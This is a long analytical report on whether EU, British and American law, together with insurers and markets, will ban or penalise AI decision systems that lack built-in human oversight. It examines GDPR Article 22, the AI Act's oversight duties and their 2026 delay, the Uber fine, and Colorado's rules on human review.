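# Will AI systems without built-in human oversight be banned or penalised by law and markets?

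## What the forecast says and what would show it true or false

Human oversight of an artificial intelligence (AI) system means the arrangements that let people monitor the system, understand its output, override it and stop it. Banks use AI to judge loan applicants, employers use it to sort job applications, and many firms now run AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. In each case the firm decides how much of the work a person checks. Checking takes time and adds to the wage bill, but a firm that skips it risks whatever legislators, courts and customers do about the mistakes.

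One common forecast is that legislators will ban AI systems without built-in human control, or that courts, insurers and buyers will make them unprofitable. Another is that these systems will outcompete those with it because they are faster and cheaper.

### The four premises

People who predict bans and penalties seldom set out the steps of the argument. Written out, it has four premises:

1. Convergence: laws are converging on a duty to build in human control.
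2. Enforcement: regulators will enforce that duty.
3. Market penalty: courts, insurers and buyers will charge more for systems that lack human control.
4. Cost: that charge will exceed what a firm saves by leaving the human out.

If the convergence and enforcement premises are both true, the law would force a system off the market even if no insurer raised its premiums. Market pressure would do the same to a system that breaks no law if the market penalty and cost premises are both true. So the forecast can be wrong about law but right about prices, or the reverse. The answer for a given system can also differ from country to country.

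Each premise has supporters. FinTech Global's *What regulators will expect*, a trade press article, describes regulators as "converging on a clearer standard", under which a firm must show that it controls its AI, can explain the results and can intervene. On enforcement, *Expect regulatory intervention to follow AI innovation*, by the law firm DAC Beachcroft, predicts tighter controls on insurers' AI after the first high-profile failures, but concedes that regulators offer guidance for now. On the market penalty, the research and advisory company Gartner (2025) predicted more than 2,000 "death by AI" legal claims by the end of 2026. Gartner (2026) repeated the figure in April and added that insurers increasingly write AI exclusions into ordinary policies. But Gartner attributes the claims to "insufficient AI risk guardrails", a much wider category than a lack of human oversight.

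The best support for the cost premise comes from economists. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that as machine output becomes cheap, profit moves to whoever can check, certify and insure it. On that view, a firm that keeps people to verify results has an advantage its rivals cannot easily copy.

### The opposing forecast

The same paper also gives the clearest explanation of how the opposite outcome could happen. Catalini and his co-authors argue that the cost of automating a task falls exponentially as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow, while the cost of verifying the result hardly falls because it depends on human time and experience. As the gap widens, more tasks become cheap to automate but too expensive to check, and deploying unchecked systems becomes "privately rational" for each firm even where the hidden harm to everyone is large. The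 supply of checkers also shrinks, because firms that automate junior work stop training future experts. They regard this as a market failure and want liability rules to correct it. Their model therefore supports either forecast, depending on whether those rules are adopted.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms that all know automation cuts workers' income and therefore total spending, yet still automate more than is best for them as a group. The model is about jobs and does not directly cover oversight, but the same competitive logic applies, because a firm that keeps its human reviewers for the common good loses business to one that does not.

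Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) go furthest, arguing in *The future of AI is already written* that full automation is "inevitable" and that regulation can only delay it. In their example, a cleaner with better tools still has to be in the room, whereas a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) argues that people remain useful as monitors only while they monitor better than machines do, and that the erosion of oversight is therefore "just a matter of time".

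Barnett and colleagues' own history weakens their argument. They attribute the restraint on nuclear power to substitutes that work about as well and cost little more. Where checking is cheap, an AI system checked by a person is a close substitute for the same system unchecked, so by their reasoning law could hold back unchecked systems in those fields. The Cosmos Institute similarly replies that competitive alternatives to full automation may exist.

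Both camps have a commercial interest in their forecasts. Gartner, which sells its clients a guide to AI governance platforms, forecasts in *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) that regulation will reach 75% of the world's economies by 2030. The same release puts compliance spending at $1 billion by 2030, which is hard to reconcile with the $5 billion by 2027 that Gartner had forecast four months earlier. On the other side, Barnett and his co-authors end their essay with a job advertisement. They run Mechanize, a startup that wants to replace human employees with AI, as Dyos (2025) reported in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*. Gartner has also made predictions that support each camp. The release that predicted 2,000 death claims also predicted that organisations using AI agents for 80% of their customer-facing processes "will dominate"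 by 2028.

### Gates and switches

"Built-in human control" can mean either an oversight component or a decision gate, and much of the disagreement comes from not saying which. An oversight component is any part of a system that makes human oversight possible, such as an approval step, an alert or a stop control. A decision gate is an oversight component that prevents the system from going on until a person approves. Alerts and stop controls are not decision gates, because they don't make the system wait for approval.

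A person is usually said to be "in the loop" if they take part in every decision before it takes effect, and "on the loop" if the system acts by itself while they watch and can step in. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, replace this spatial metaphor with a causal test, which is whether the system would still produce a decision without the person. If it wouldn't, the person is in the loop. Baum and Laux call this arrangement a gate, and an example is a payment that waits for a manager's click. If the system would carry on and the person could only prevent or change the result, the person is on the loop. They call this a switch, and an example is a payment that goes through in ten minutes unless the manager stops it, although the manager's screen might look almost the same in both cases.

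A person can oversee an AI system by setting limits before it starts, watching it live, or reading its logs every week and adjusting it for the future. Baum and Laux give the example of a car's emergency braking, which is too fast for anyone to correct in the moment, though a person can adjust its sensitivity beforehand.

An approval step doesn't guarantee oversight either, because the person in the loop may click "approve" on every case without judging any of them. Baum and Laux think a well-prepared person who monitors the system and can stop it may protect people better. Experiments are needed to find out how reviewers actually perform. Many designs combine approval and monitoring. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends monitoring as the normal arrangement, with individual approval for cases above a set value or where the people affected are vulnerable.

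### Four kinds of legal rule

Laws that bear on human control come in four kinds, and most real statutes combine them.

A ban on solely automated decisions forbids firms from making certain decisions about people without meaningful human involvement. The standard example is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. It covers decisions with legal or "similarly significant" effects, except where the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. *Humanwashing* (2026) points out a known flaw in rules of this type. If a regulation exempts any system with a human role, it rewards firms for describing a human who is involved in name only.

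The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, which face its strictest requirements short of a ban, to be designed for human oversight. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), this means a human must be able to override the system but need not be present.

Under a right to human review, the system makes the decision and the person affected can object afterwards. Britain adopted this model for most decisions in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. Since 5 February 2026, firms there must tell people about significant automated decisions, let them comment on and contest those decisions, and provide human intervention on request. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

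An accountability rule makes a named person or firm answer for outcomes but does not prescribe who approves what. According to *Autonomous AI Has Made Accountability Impossible to Avoid*, an article by the software vendor Fulcrum Digital, California's Assembly Bill 316 is such a rule and bars employers from arguing in their defence that the AI acted autonomously. The law has been in force since 1 January 2026.

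Only the ban and the design duty can make a system without a gate unlawful in itself. The ban does so directly, because no person takes part in the decision. The design duty does so if nothing else in the system provides the oversight a gate would, so a system with live monitoring, an override and a stop control may comply without one. A review right doesn't change the system, but it requires the firm to have staff review decisions that people object to. An accountability rule lets the firm run any system but makes it liable for harm the system causes.

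### One loan system in three designs

Suppose a bank uses an AI system to assess online loan applications. In one design, an officer approves or refuses every application after seeing the system's recommendation. In another, the officer sees only the applications the system flags as unusual, and the system decides the rest. In a third, no officer sees any application and nobody watches the system run.

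| Rule | Officer decides every case | Officer sees flagged cases | No person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on solely automated decisions | Lawful if the officer really decides | Unflagged cases need an exception | Every case needs an exception |
| Duty to design for oversight | Lawful if the officer can understand, override and stop the system | Lawful if staff can also monitor and override unflagged cases | Unlawful, unless limits set in advance are enough |
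| Right to human review afterwards | Lawful; some statutes still require review on request | Lawful if applicants can obtain review | Lawful if the bank adds a review desk |
| Accountability rule | Lawful; the bank answers for errors | Lawful; the bank answers for errors | Lawful; the bank answers for errors |

How the ban applies depends on what counts as a human decision. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (automated decision-making), draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, requires a reviewer to consider the relevant data before each decision takes effect. The reviewer must have the training to understand the system and the authority to change the result. Spot checks don't meet this test because no human reviews the unchecked decisions. Human work at the design stage doesn't meet it either.

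The flagged-cases design is hard to defend under that test. The bank could improve its position by sending every refusal to an officer, since the GDPR gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a significant decision. The flagging may also be a problem, because ICO guidance counts the automated triage of patients as a solely automated decision, and sorting applicants into fast and slow queues is similar.

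Even assigning an officer to every case may not be enough. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case before the EU's highest court, concerned a German woman who was refused a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA argued that its customers made the actual decisions. As Baum and Laux note, the court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. If a bank buys its scores, the legally relevant decision may therefore take place before its officer opens the file.

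It is an open question whether the design with no person can meet a design duty through limits set in advance. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that such limits are compatible with the AI Act, but presents them as a complement to live oversight. A bank that relied on them alone would go further than the paper does.

Review rights also differ in which decisions they cover. The British right covers only solely automated decisions, so it doesn't apply when a bank officer really makes the decision. The EU's new consumer credit directive lets the borrower demand human intervention whenever the assessment "involves" automated processing, according to the European Parliament's summary, so it covers all three designs. According to the timetable in EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2225* (2023), the directive has applied since 20 November 2026.

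### What would count for and against each premise

Counting laws can overstate convergence. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) examined more than 40 regulatory documents and found overlapping controls alongside requirements specific to each jurisdiction. It is more useful to count bans and design duties, because even a hundred accountability rules would leave a loan system without built-in human oversight lawful everywhere. New bans or design duties in countries that have neither would support the premise. Replacing a ban with a right to review is evidence against it. Britain has done this, moving from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards", as Erskine-Fox puts it in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

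A fine or an order against a firm solely for lacking an oversight component, before anyone was harmed, would be strong evidence for the forecast on enforcement. Further delay would count against it. SAS, which sells AI governance software, pictured regulators routinely checking recruitment systems by mid-2026, but the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for such systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that a British parliamentary committee had accused the country's financial regulators of a "wait and see" approach.

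The market penalty premise holds if, of two similar systems, the one without human control costs more to insure, sells for less or leads to greater losses in court. An insurance exclusion for all AI does not show this, because it affects both systems equally. Even 2,000 death claims would not show it unless claimants did better against systems without human control. Insurers may not be able to price this difference yet. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that they cannot see how customers govern their systems or whether the claimed controls exist. It would also count against the premise if insurers gave the same credit for a machine monitor as for a human one. A lawyer at DAC Beachcroft already treats the two as alternatives, provided that there is some independent monitoring.

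The cost premise would be more credible if firms removed their human reviewers, paid the resulting claims and premiums, and then reinstated the reviewers. It would be less credible if firms without reviewers paid those claims and premiums and still took their rivals' customers. *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that industry participants have told the Bank of England that the human-in-the-loop model is breaking down as AI spreads through regulated firms. This evidence is only suggestive because it doesn't measure costs. If those firms respond by replacing approval steps with off switches, the forecast will have failed for approval steps but may still hold for oversight components in general.

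## What European and British law requires

Courts and regulators in the EU already apply the GDPR's ban on solely automated decisions, while the AI Act's duty to design high-risk systems for human oversight begins in December 2027. Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, but it inherited the GDPR's ban when it left the EU and has since loosened it.

### The ban on solely automated decisions

The ban began in France, where the data protection act of January 1978 forbade judges to base a decision about someone's conduct on an automated profile of them. But public authorities and private firms could use a computer profile as long as it wasn't the sole basis for the decision. The word "sole" or "solely" has stayed in the rule ever since, and many disputes are about how much a person must do before a decision stops being solely automated.

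The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 extended the idea to every member state. Article 15 gave people a right not to be subject to a decision that significantly affected them and was based solely on automated evaluation of, for example, their creditworthiness or performance at work. It made exceptions for contracts and for decisions authorised by law.

The GDPR replaced the Directive in May 2018. Article 22 keeps the same structure and adds explicit consent as a third exception. A firm that relies on consent or a contract must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision, so it needs staff to handle these requests even if its system can lawfully run without a decision gate. For health data and other sensitive data, the firm needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide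 annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The contract exception covers only decisions that are "necessary" for the contract. In guidelines first issued in 2017, the EU's data protection authorities wrote that automation isn't necessary if a less intrusive method would work. But they added that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one post may need an automated system to draw up a shortlist. On that reasoning, the more decisions a firm has to make, the more easily it can justify making them without human involvement.

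### When a score counts as the decision

The EU Court of Justice held in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the person affected invokes it. Because the article is phrased as a right, firms could previously argue that they were free to automate until somebody objected.

The same judgment settled when a credit score itself counts as a decision. Germany's highest civil court had reasoned in 2014 that a score only prepares the lender's decision. The administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the SCHUFA case, doubted this because lenders almost always refused a consumer loan when the score was too low. The Court of Justice ruled that a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, applicants would be left without an explanation, because the lender couldn't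 explain a score it hadn't calculated and the agency wouldn't have to explain it, having formally decided nothing.

Whether this applies depends on how customers use the score. A lender that treats it as one input among several, and often departs from it, doesn't draw strongly on it. The same reasoning could apply outside credit. A vendor that ranks job applicants could be making prohibited decisions itself if employers nearly always follow the ranking, even though a recruiter at each one signs the rejection letters.

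### The Uber cases

Two disputes over Uber's treatment of its drivers show what regulators and courts accept as human involvement. In the first, drivers sued in Amsterdam after Uber accused them of fraud and they lost their accounts. Uber replied that its staff had investigated each case, and the district court accepted this in 2021. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed the ruling in April 2023. It found the staff's role little more than symbolic, because Uber hadn't shown what its reviewers were qualified to judge. A firm that relies on human review must therefore be able to prove that the review was real.

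The second dispute concerned decisions that no human reviewed. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026) ranks this as the second-largest GDPR fine so far. Uber's software temporarily deactivated the accounts of drivers it flagged for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. If the ratings stayed low, the deactivation became permanent. The French regulator, CNIL, which received the original complaint, cites a "complete absence of human intervention" in *Automated decisions* (2026). Monique Verdier, the Dutch authority's deputy chair, said a human should have reviewed the decisions first, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations*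 (2026).

The Uber fine is the best evidence so far that European regulators will punish a firm for leaving people out of automated decisions, but it supports the forecast less strongly than its size suggests. The drivers had already lost income, so the regulator was responding to harm. The fine also covers Uber's failure to tell drivers about the automated decisions. Enforcement was slow, since CNIL received the complaint in 2020 and the conduct dates from 2018 to 2022. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. Hennis reports that the company calls the amount disproportionate and says people now take part in these decisions.

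Hennis, a compliance consultant, concludes that a firm can't pass this duty to its software supplier by contract, because Article 22 binds whoever makes the decision about the person. That reasoning fits Uber, which both built and used the system. Since the SCHUFA ruling, however, the supplier may be bound as well.

A newer EU law, the Platform Work Directive, is even stricter on firms like Uber. It requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account, with no exception for consent or contractual necessity. Few other European rules require a human decision so explicitly. Member states had to write the directive into national law by 2 December 2026.

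### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing the general rule by rewording Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The three exceptions would stay, but a decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it. This would remove the main obstacle in the 2017 guidelines. A bank could then let its system decide every online loan application without asking for consent, as long as it provided human intervention on request.

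The proposal is not yet law. The member states' governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They now have to negotiate with the European Parliament and the Commission, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, which lists the definition of personal data, AI training and cookies as the governments' priorities. Until the three institutions agree, the existing Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment apply.

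### Which systems the AI Act treats as high-risk

A system can become high-risk under the AI Act by either of two routes. One is its use. Annex III of the Act lists eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services, such as credit and public benefits
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Within each area the Act specifies particular uses. Assessing a person's creditworthiness is on the list, for example, but detecting financial fraud is not.

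An AI system is also high-risk if it is a safety component of a product regulated under safety law, such as a medical device or a lift, and that product needs an independent safety assessment.

Neither route depends on whether a person approves the system's output. A credit system is high-risk whether it only advises a loan officer or refuses applicants by itself. If a person genuinely decides each case, the bank may fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but the AI Act still applies. AI agents get no special treatment either. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds a list of system types for the bodies that inspect high-risk systems, and the list includes "Agentic AI".

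### What providers and deployers must do

Article 14 is addressed to the provider, the firm that develops the system. Its text, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 14 Human Oversight* reproduces, requires a design that people can effectively oversee while the system is in use. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong
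- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or a similar procedure

These are mostly powers to watch and correct. None requires the system to wait for approval, so a high-risk system may comply without a decision gate. Whether a firm can rely solely on limits set in advance remains an open question, but the words "while the system is in use" make that position hard to defend, since nobody would be overseeing the system once it was running.

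Article 14 doesn't always require the provider to build human control into the software. The provider may instead specify measures for the deployer, the firm that uses the system, to carry out, such as having a supervisor check a sample of decisions each day. The measures must be in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context. A forecast that the law will make built-in human control mandatory therefore overstates what even Europe's strictest general AI statute requires. The statute's preamble comes closer to this, calling "where appropriate" for constraints that the system can't override.

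Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it presents a serious risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. The deployer can organise its staff as it chooses, and the Act sets no minimum number of overseers per system or minimum time per case. A bank could assign one trained employee to a system that handles thousands of applications a day, although a regulator might well doubt that this oversight was effective.

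### Two people for biometric identification

Only one rule in the AI Act forbids acting on a system's output until people have confirmed it. When a remote biometric system, such as a camera with face recognition, identifies someone, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before the deployer may act on it. The rule does not cover systems that only verify that a person is who they claim to be, such as an airport gate that compares a traveller with their passport.

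The two-person check is less strict than it first appears. According to the preamble, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, one of the two people may be the system's operator, and automatic log entries can be enough to record both checks. EU or national law may also waive the rule as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to arrest or deportation.

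Since February 2025, the Act has separately banned police from using live face recognition in public places, except for a few purposes such as finding a missing person. Even then, police may not take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output.

### The exemption for minor tasks

Article 6(3) exempts a system in one of the eight areas if it poses no significant risk, for example because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. To qualify, the system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has finished, detect departures from earlier decision patterns, or prepare for an assessment. The Act's examples include software that sorts incoming documents, improves the language of a draft, or checks whether a teacher's marks depart from that teacher's usual pattern.

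A provider might hope to use the exemption by describing its system as preparation for a human decision. A recruitment tool might rank candidates for a manager who accepts the top five without opening a file. This should fail for two reasons. The exemption depends on whether the system influences the outcome, and a ranking that the manager always follows does. The Act also denies the exemption to any system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate them automatically, as most hiring and credit tools do. A nominal reviewer therefore does not help the provider under the AI Act, much as Uber's reviewers did not help Uber under the GDPR.

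Providers assess for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption, which is its weak point. A provider that claims it must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database, and regulators can ask to see the assessment. The EU's amending regulation keeps these duties but shortens the registration form.

### The fines

Under the AI Act, a provider that breaches Article 14, or a deployer that breaches Article 26, faces a fine of at most €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The higher maximum often cited in articles about the Act, €35 million or 7%, applies only to banned practices.

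| Breach | Maximum fine | For a firm with €2 billion turnover | Rule applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solely automated decision under GDPR Article 22 | €20 million or 4% | €80 million | May 2018 |
| High-risk duties under the AI Act | €15 million or 3% | €60 million | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Banned practices under the AI Act | €35 million or 7% | €140 million | February 2025; December 2026 for two new bans |

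The higher of the two figures is normally the maximum fine. Under the AI Act, the lower figure applies to small and medium-sized firms, and the 2026 amendments extended this to slightly larger companies. The older privacy rule carries a larger maximum fine than the new duty to design for human oversight.

The Act bans some practices even if a person approves each case. These include manipulating people in harmful ways, social scoring and building face databases by scraping photographs from the internet. For software that predicts whether someone will commit a crime, the ban partly depends on human involvement. The Act bans such software if it relies solely on profiling, but permits it if it supports a human assessment based on facts linked to a crime.

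### Did the EU retreat in 2026?

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amends the AI Act, came into force on 27 July 2026. It delayed the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the eight listed areas, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Since 2 December 2026, it has also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

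One reading is that only the dates moved. Articles 14 and 26 keep their wording, and the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* describes the changes as targeted and the core requirements as intact. The online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* calls it misleading to say that the Act "was delayed", since the amendments also added two bans and gave the EU's AI Office new powers to investigate and fine. The reasons legislators give in the preamble support this reading: technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and keeping the old date would have raised costs without justification.

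Parts of the text support the other reading, that the EU is backing away. Firms previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now must only "support" that knowledge. Legislators narrowed the definition of a safety component. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where it will limit duties for regulated products, possibly including those in Article 14, because other product laws already give equal protection. Machinery is no longer under the full high-risk regime, though *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* requires the Commission to write matching requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028.

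The exemption for existing systems matters more for human oversight than any of these changes. The AI Act's high-risk duties don't apply to a system that was on the market before the start date unless its design changes significantly. According to the preamble to the EU's amending regulation, a provider that lawfully sold one unit before that date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030. By delaying the start date by sixteen months, the EU therefore permanently exempted every unchanged private-sector system that providers launch during the delay. In November 2027, a vendor could release a recruitment tool with no override and still be selling it lawfully under the AI Act in 2035.

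Few vendors will leave their software unchanged for that long, and a major redesign ends the exemption. It is less clear whether routine retraining would. On balance, the EU has kept the duty but weakened its effect on the systems firms will be using at the end of the decade. The two new bans don't offset this, because they concern harmful content. The safeguards the preamble suggests for complying with them, such as refusal training and content filters, don't include human approval of each image.

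### How Britain loosened its rule

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in Britain's version of the GDPR with four new articles, in force since 5 February 2026. Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement, and requires firms to consider how far the decision rests on profiling. Article 22B keeps the tighter limits for sensitive data. Article 22C requires firms to inform people, hear their objections and provide human intervention on request. Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation which human involvement counts as meaningful and which effects as significant.

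A British firm used to need consent, a contract or a law to automate a significant decision. Now it can usually rely on any ordinary ground for using personal data, including its own "legitimate interests". If Uber suspended drivers in Britain today over low ratings, the lack of a reviewer would not in itself make the suspension unlawful, but failing to inform the drivers or refusing them a human review still would.

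People can still challenge an automated decision under the new act, but the burden is now on them. A driver who loses a week's income has to object before anybody looks at the case, and some drivers won't. Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, told a parliamentary committee that the government's approach and the act had "decimated" protection against automated decisions, Computer Weekly reported. That overstates the change, since the right to challenge remains.

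The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights calls for a dedicated AI Bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses of AI in its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (14 September 2026). On automated decisions, the committee wrote that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" (quoted in Crick, *Human rights in the loop*, 2026). It wants reviewers who are informed and independent enough to form their own view. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers also need the time and practical power to act on that view. According to Crick, the committee also recommended prior approval for high-risk systems and a ban on very powerful systems that could escape human control.

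None of this is law. The government had two months to respond, and the campaign group Privacy International reports in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the deadline passed without any commitments.

### Which systems without a gate are unlawful

The table applies these rules to four systems that act without waiting for anyone's approval.

| System | EU today | EU from 2 December 2027 | Britain today |
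|---|---|---|---|
| App suspends workers over low ratings | Unlawful on the Dutch regulator's view | Still unlawful; new systems must also allow oversight | Lawful with safeguards |
| Bank's system refuses online loan applications | Needs consent, contractual necessity or legal authorisation | Same; new systems must also allow oversight | Lawful with safeguards |
| Face recognition leads to serious action against a person | Unlawful, with narrow exceptions | Two people must also confirm each match, with exceptions for police and borders | Unlawful, with narrow exceptions |
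| Agent reorders stock or writes code | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |

The change in December 2027 affects new or significantly redesigned systems in the eight areas if nobody can effectively monitor, override or stop them. A recruitment tool that rejects applicants on its own could still satisfy the AI Act if trained staff watched it and could reverse its decisions, but the employer would also need an exception under Article 22.

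The EU date also matters for British firms, because the AI Act covers foreign providers that sell into the EU and foreign firms whose systems produce output for use there. A London company that uses AI to screen candidates for a Berlin employer will have to comply.

Many commercial systems fall under neither the automated-decision rules nor the high-risk duties, including those that assess loans to companies, set warehouse stock levels or test software. Article 22 doesn't cover these uses because it concerns only significant decisions about individuals. The AI Act also exempts military and national security systems. The Commission can add new uses to Annex III, but only within the eight existing areas, so extending the oversight duty to an agent that buys supplies or writes code would take new legislation. The firm that runs such an agent may still have to pay for damage the agent causes,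 and the EU's new product liability rules will cover defective software that providers put on the market after 9 December 2026.

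## What American and Asian law requires, and whether the rules are converging

The United States has no general federal law on human oversight of AI, so most American rules come from the states. They differ in when a person must act. *What are the ADM safeguards?*, guidance from Britain's ICO, distinguishes "human involvement" in making a decision from "human intervention", a review that someone requests afterwards. Colorado and California have mostly chosen intervention. Some state health laws require involvement, because a clinician has to make the decision.

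### Colorado's first law and its replacement

Colorado passed a broad law on AI decisions in May 2024 and repealed it two years later, before it had taken effect. The 2024 act would have required firms to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems, assess each system's impact every year and run a risk management programme, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. It would not have required a person to approve decisions, but people could have appealed decisions that went against them, with human review where technically feasible.

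Businesses complained that the act would stifle innovation. In April 2026 Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued to stop it, and the US Justice Department filed its own complaint. A federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April, as the compliance firm KPA reports. Four days later, legislators introduced a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records that the bill passed the House by 57 votes to 6 and the Senate by 34 to 1. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May. The old act was due to take effect about six weeks later, on 30 June, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*.

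The new act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It drops the duty of care and the annual assessments but keeps a right to human review. Firms will have to offer that review "to the extent commercially reasonable", whereas the old act required it if technically feasible. Almost any review is technically feasible, so firms will have more grounds to refuse one. However, the new act defines a proper review, which the old one didn't.

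The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. It applies if a system's output "materially influences" the decision, meaning the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The bill does not cover fraud prevention, advertising, cybersecurity or insurers that follow Colorado's separate insurance rules. It also excludes most work by health providers and health plans, but it does cover their hiring.

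A firm must tell people that it uses such a system, and a prominent public notice is enough. If the decision goes against someone, the firm has 30 days to explain in plain language what it decided and what part the system played. The person can then ask how to correct wrong data and can request a "meaningful human review". The reviewer must:

- have the authority to approve, change or override the decision
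- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available
- have training in how to conduct the review
- not default to the system's output
- have enough information to understand the output's intended use, its limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the main factors that produced it

A reviewer who reads only the system's summary of a job application would fail this test, because the application itself is the primary evidence. The requirement not to default to the output is harder to check. A firm can show a regulator its reviewers' training records, but it probably needs cases where reviewers disagreed with the system to show that they think for themselves.

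The words "commercially reasonable" could weaken the right to review most at firms that automate heavily. A lender that refuses 100,000 small loans a year might argue that reviewing each refusal would cost more than the loans would earn. The state attorney general has since adopted rules on when a firm may decline a request for review, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). The law firm Seyfarth's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026) explained that an August draft of those rules favoured review where a refusal would severely and irreversibly deny someone a basic need.

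### The presumption that a score mattered

Under rules the Colorado attorney general adopted on 19 November 2026, it is not enough for a firm to say that a person makes the final decision, as many do when asked about their AI. The adopted text is quoted in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026). If a system ranks, scores, classifies or recommends a person, and the firm looks at the result before or during the decision, the rules presume that the result materially influenced the decision. The act then applies unless the firm can prove otherwise.

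To rebut the presumption, the firm needs evidence about the person who decided. The relevant factors are whether that person independently analysed substantial information other than the system's output, and had reasonable time to do so, subject expertise and the authority to conduct a separate review. A record of decisions that went against the system also counts in the firm's favour.

In one example from the rules, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence that the manager also read the samples and did the interviews. The employer cannot rebut it if the manager simply hires the top name on a ranked list.

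Business groups had wanted a lighter test. In July the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) asked the state to exclude any decision made by a person who exercises independent judgment, even if that person often agrees with the system. It argued that what matters is whether the reviewer can override the output, "not whether they routinely do so". The adopted rules do exempt decisions made with independent judgment, but the employer has to prove that the reviewer exercised it, and actual overrides help to show this.

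Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't apply when a person really decides. In Colorado, however, if a recruiter really decides but keeps no records, the employer has the same duties as if the software had decided alone. An approval step therefore brings a Colorado employer little legal benefit unless the employer also pays for documentation. The presumption determines only whether the act applies, not whether the employer discriminated.

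The rules also limit how cheaply a firm can provide the review. The firm must confirm a request within 10 days and finish the review within 45, and AI "may not assist". A firm therefore cannot have one model prepare a case file on another model's decision for an employee to sign.

### A small budget and a court order

The maximum penalty is $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff. Colorado's consumer protection law counts each affected consumer separately, so a firm that ignored 500 valid requests for review could in theory owe $10 million.

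Several provisions make such a penalty unlikely. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and rejected applicants gain no new right to sue. Until 2030, the attorney general must first give a firm 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed, unless the firm broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. An employer caught without a review process could usually set one up within that time and pay nothing. The act gives the Department of Law $46,190 for the first budget year, on the assumption that the work needs 0.4 of a full-time employee.

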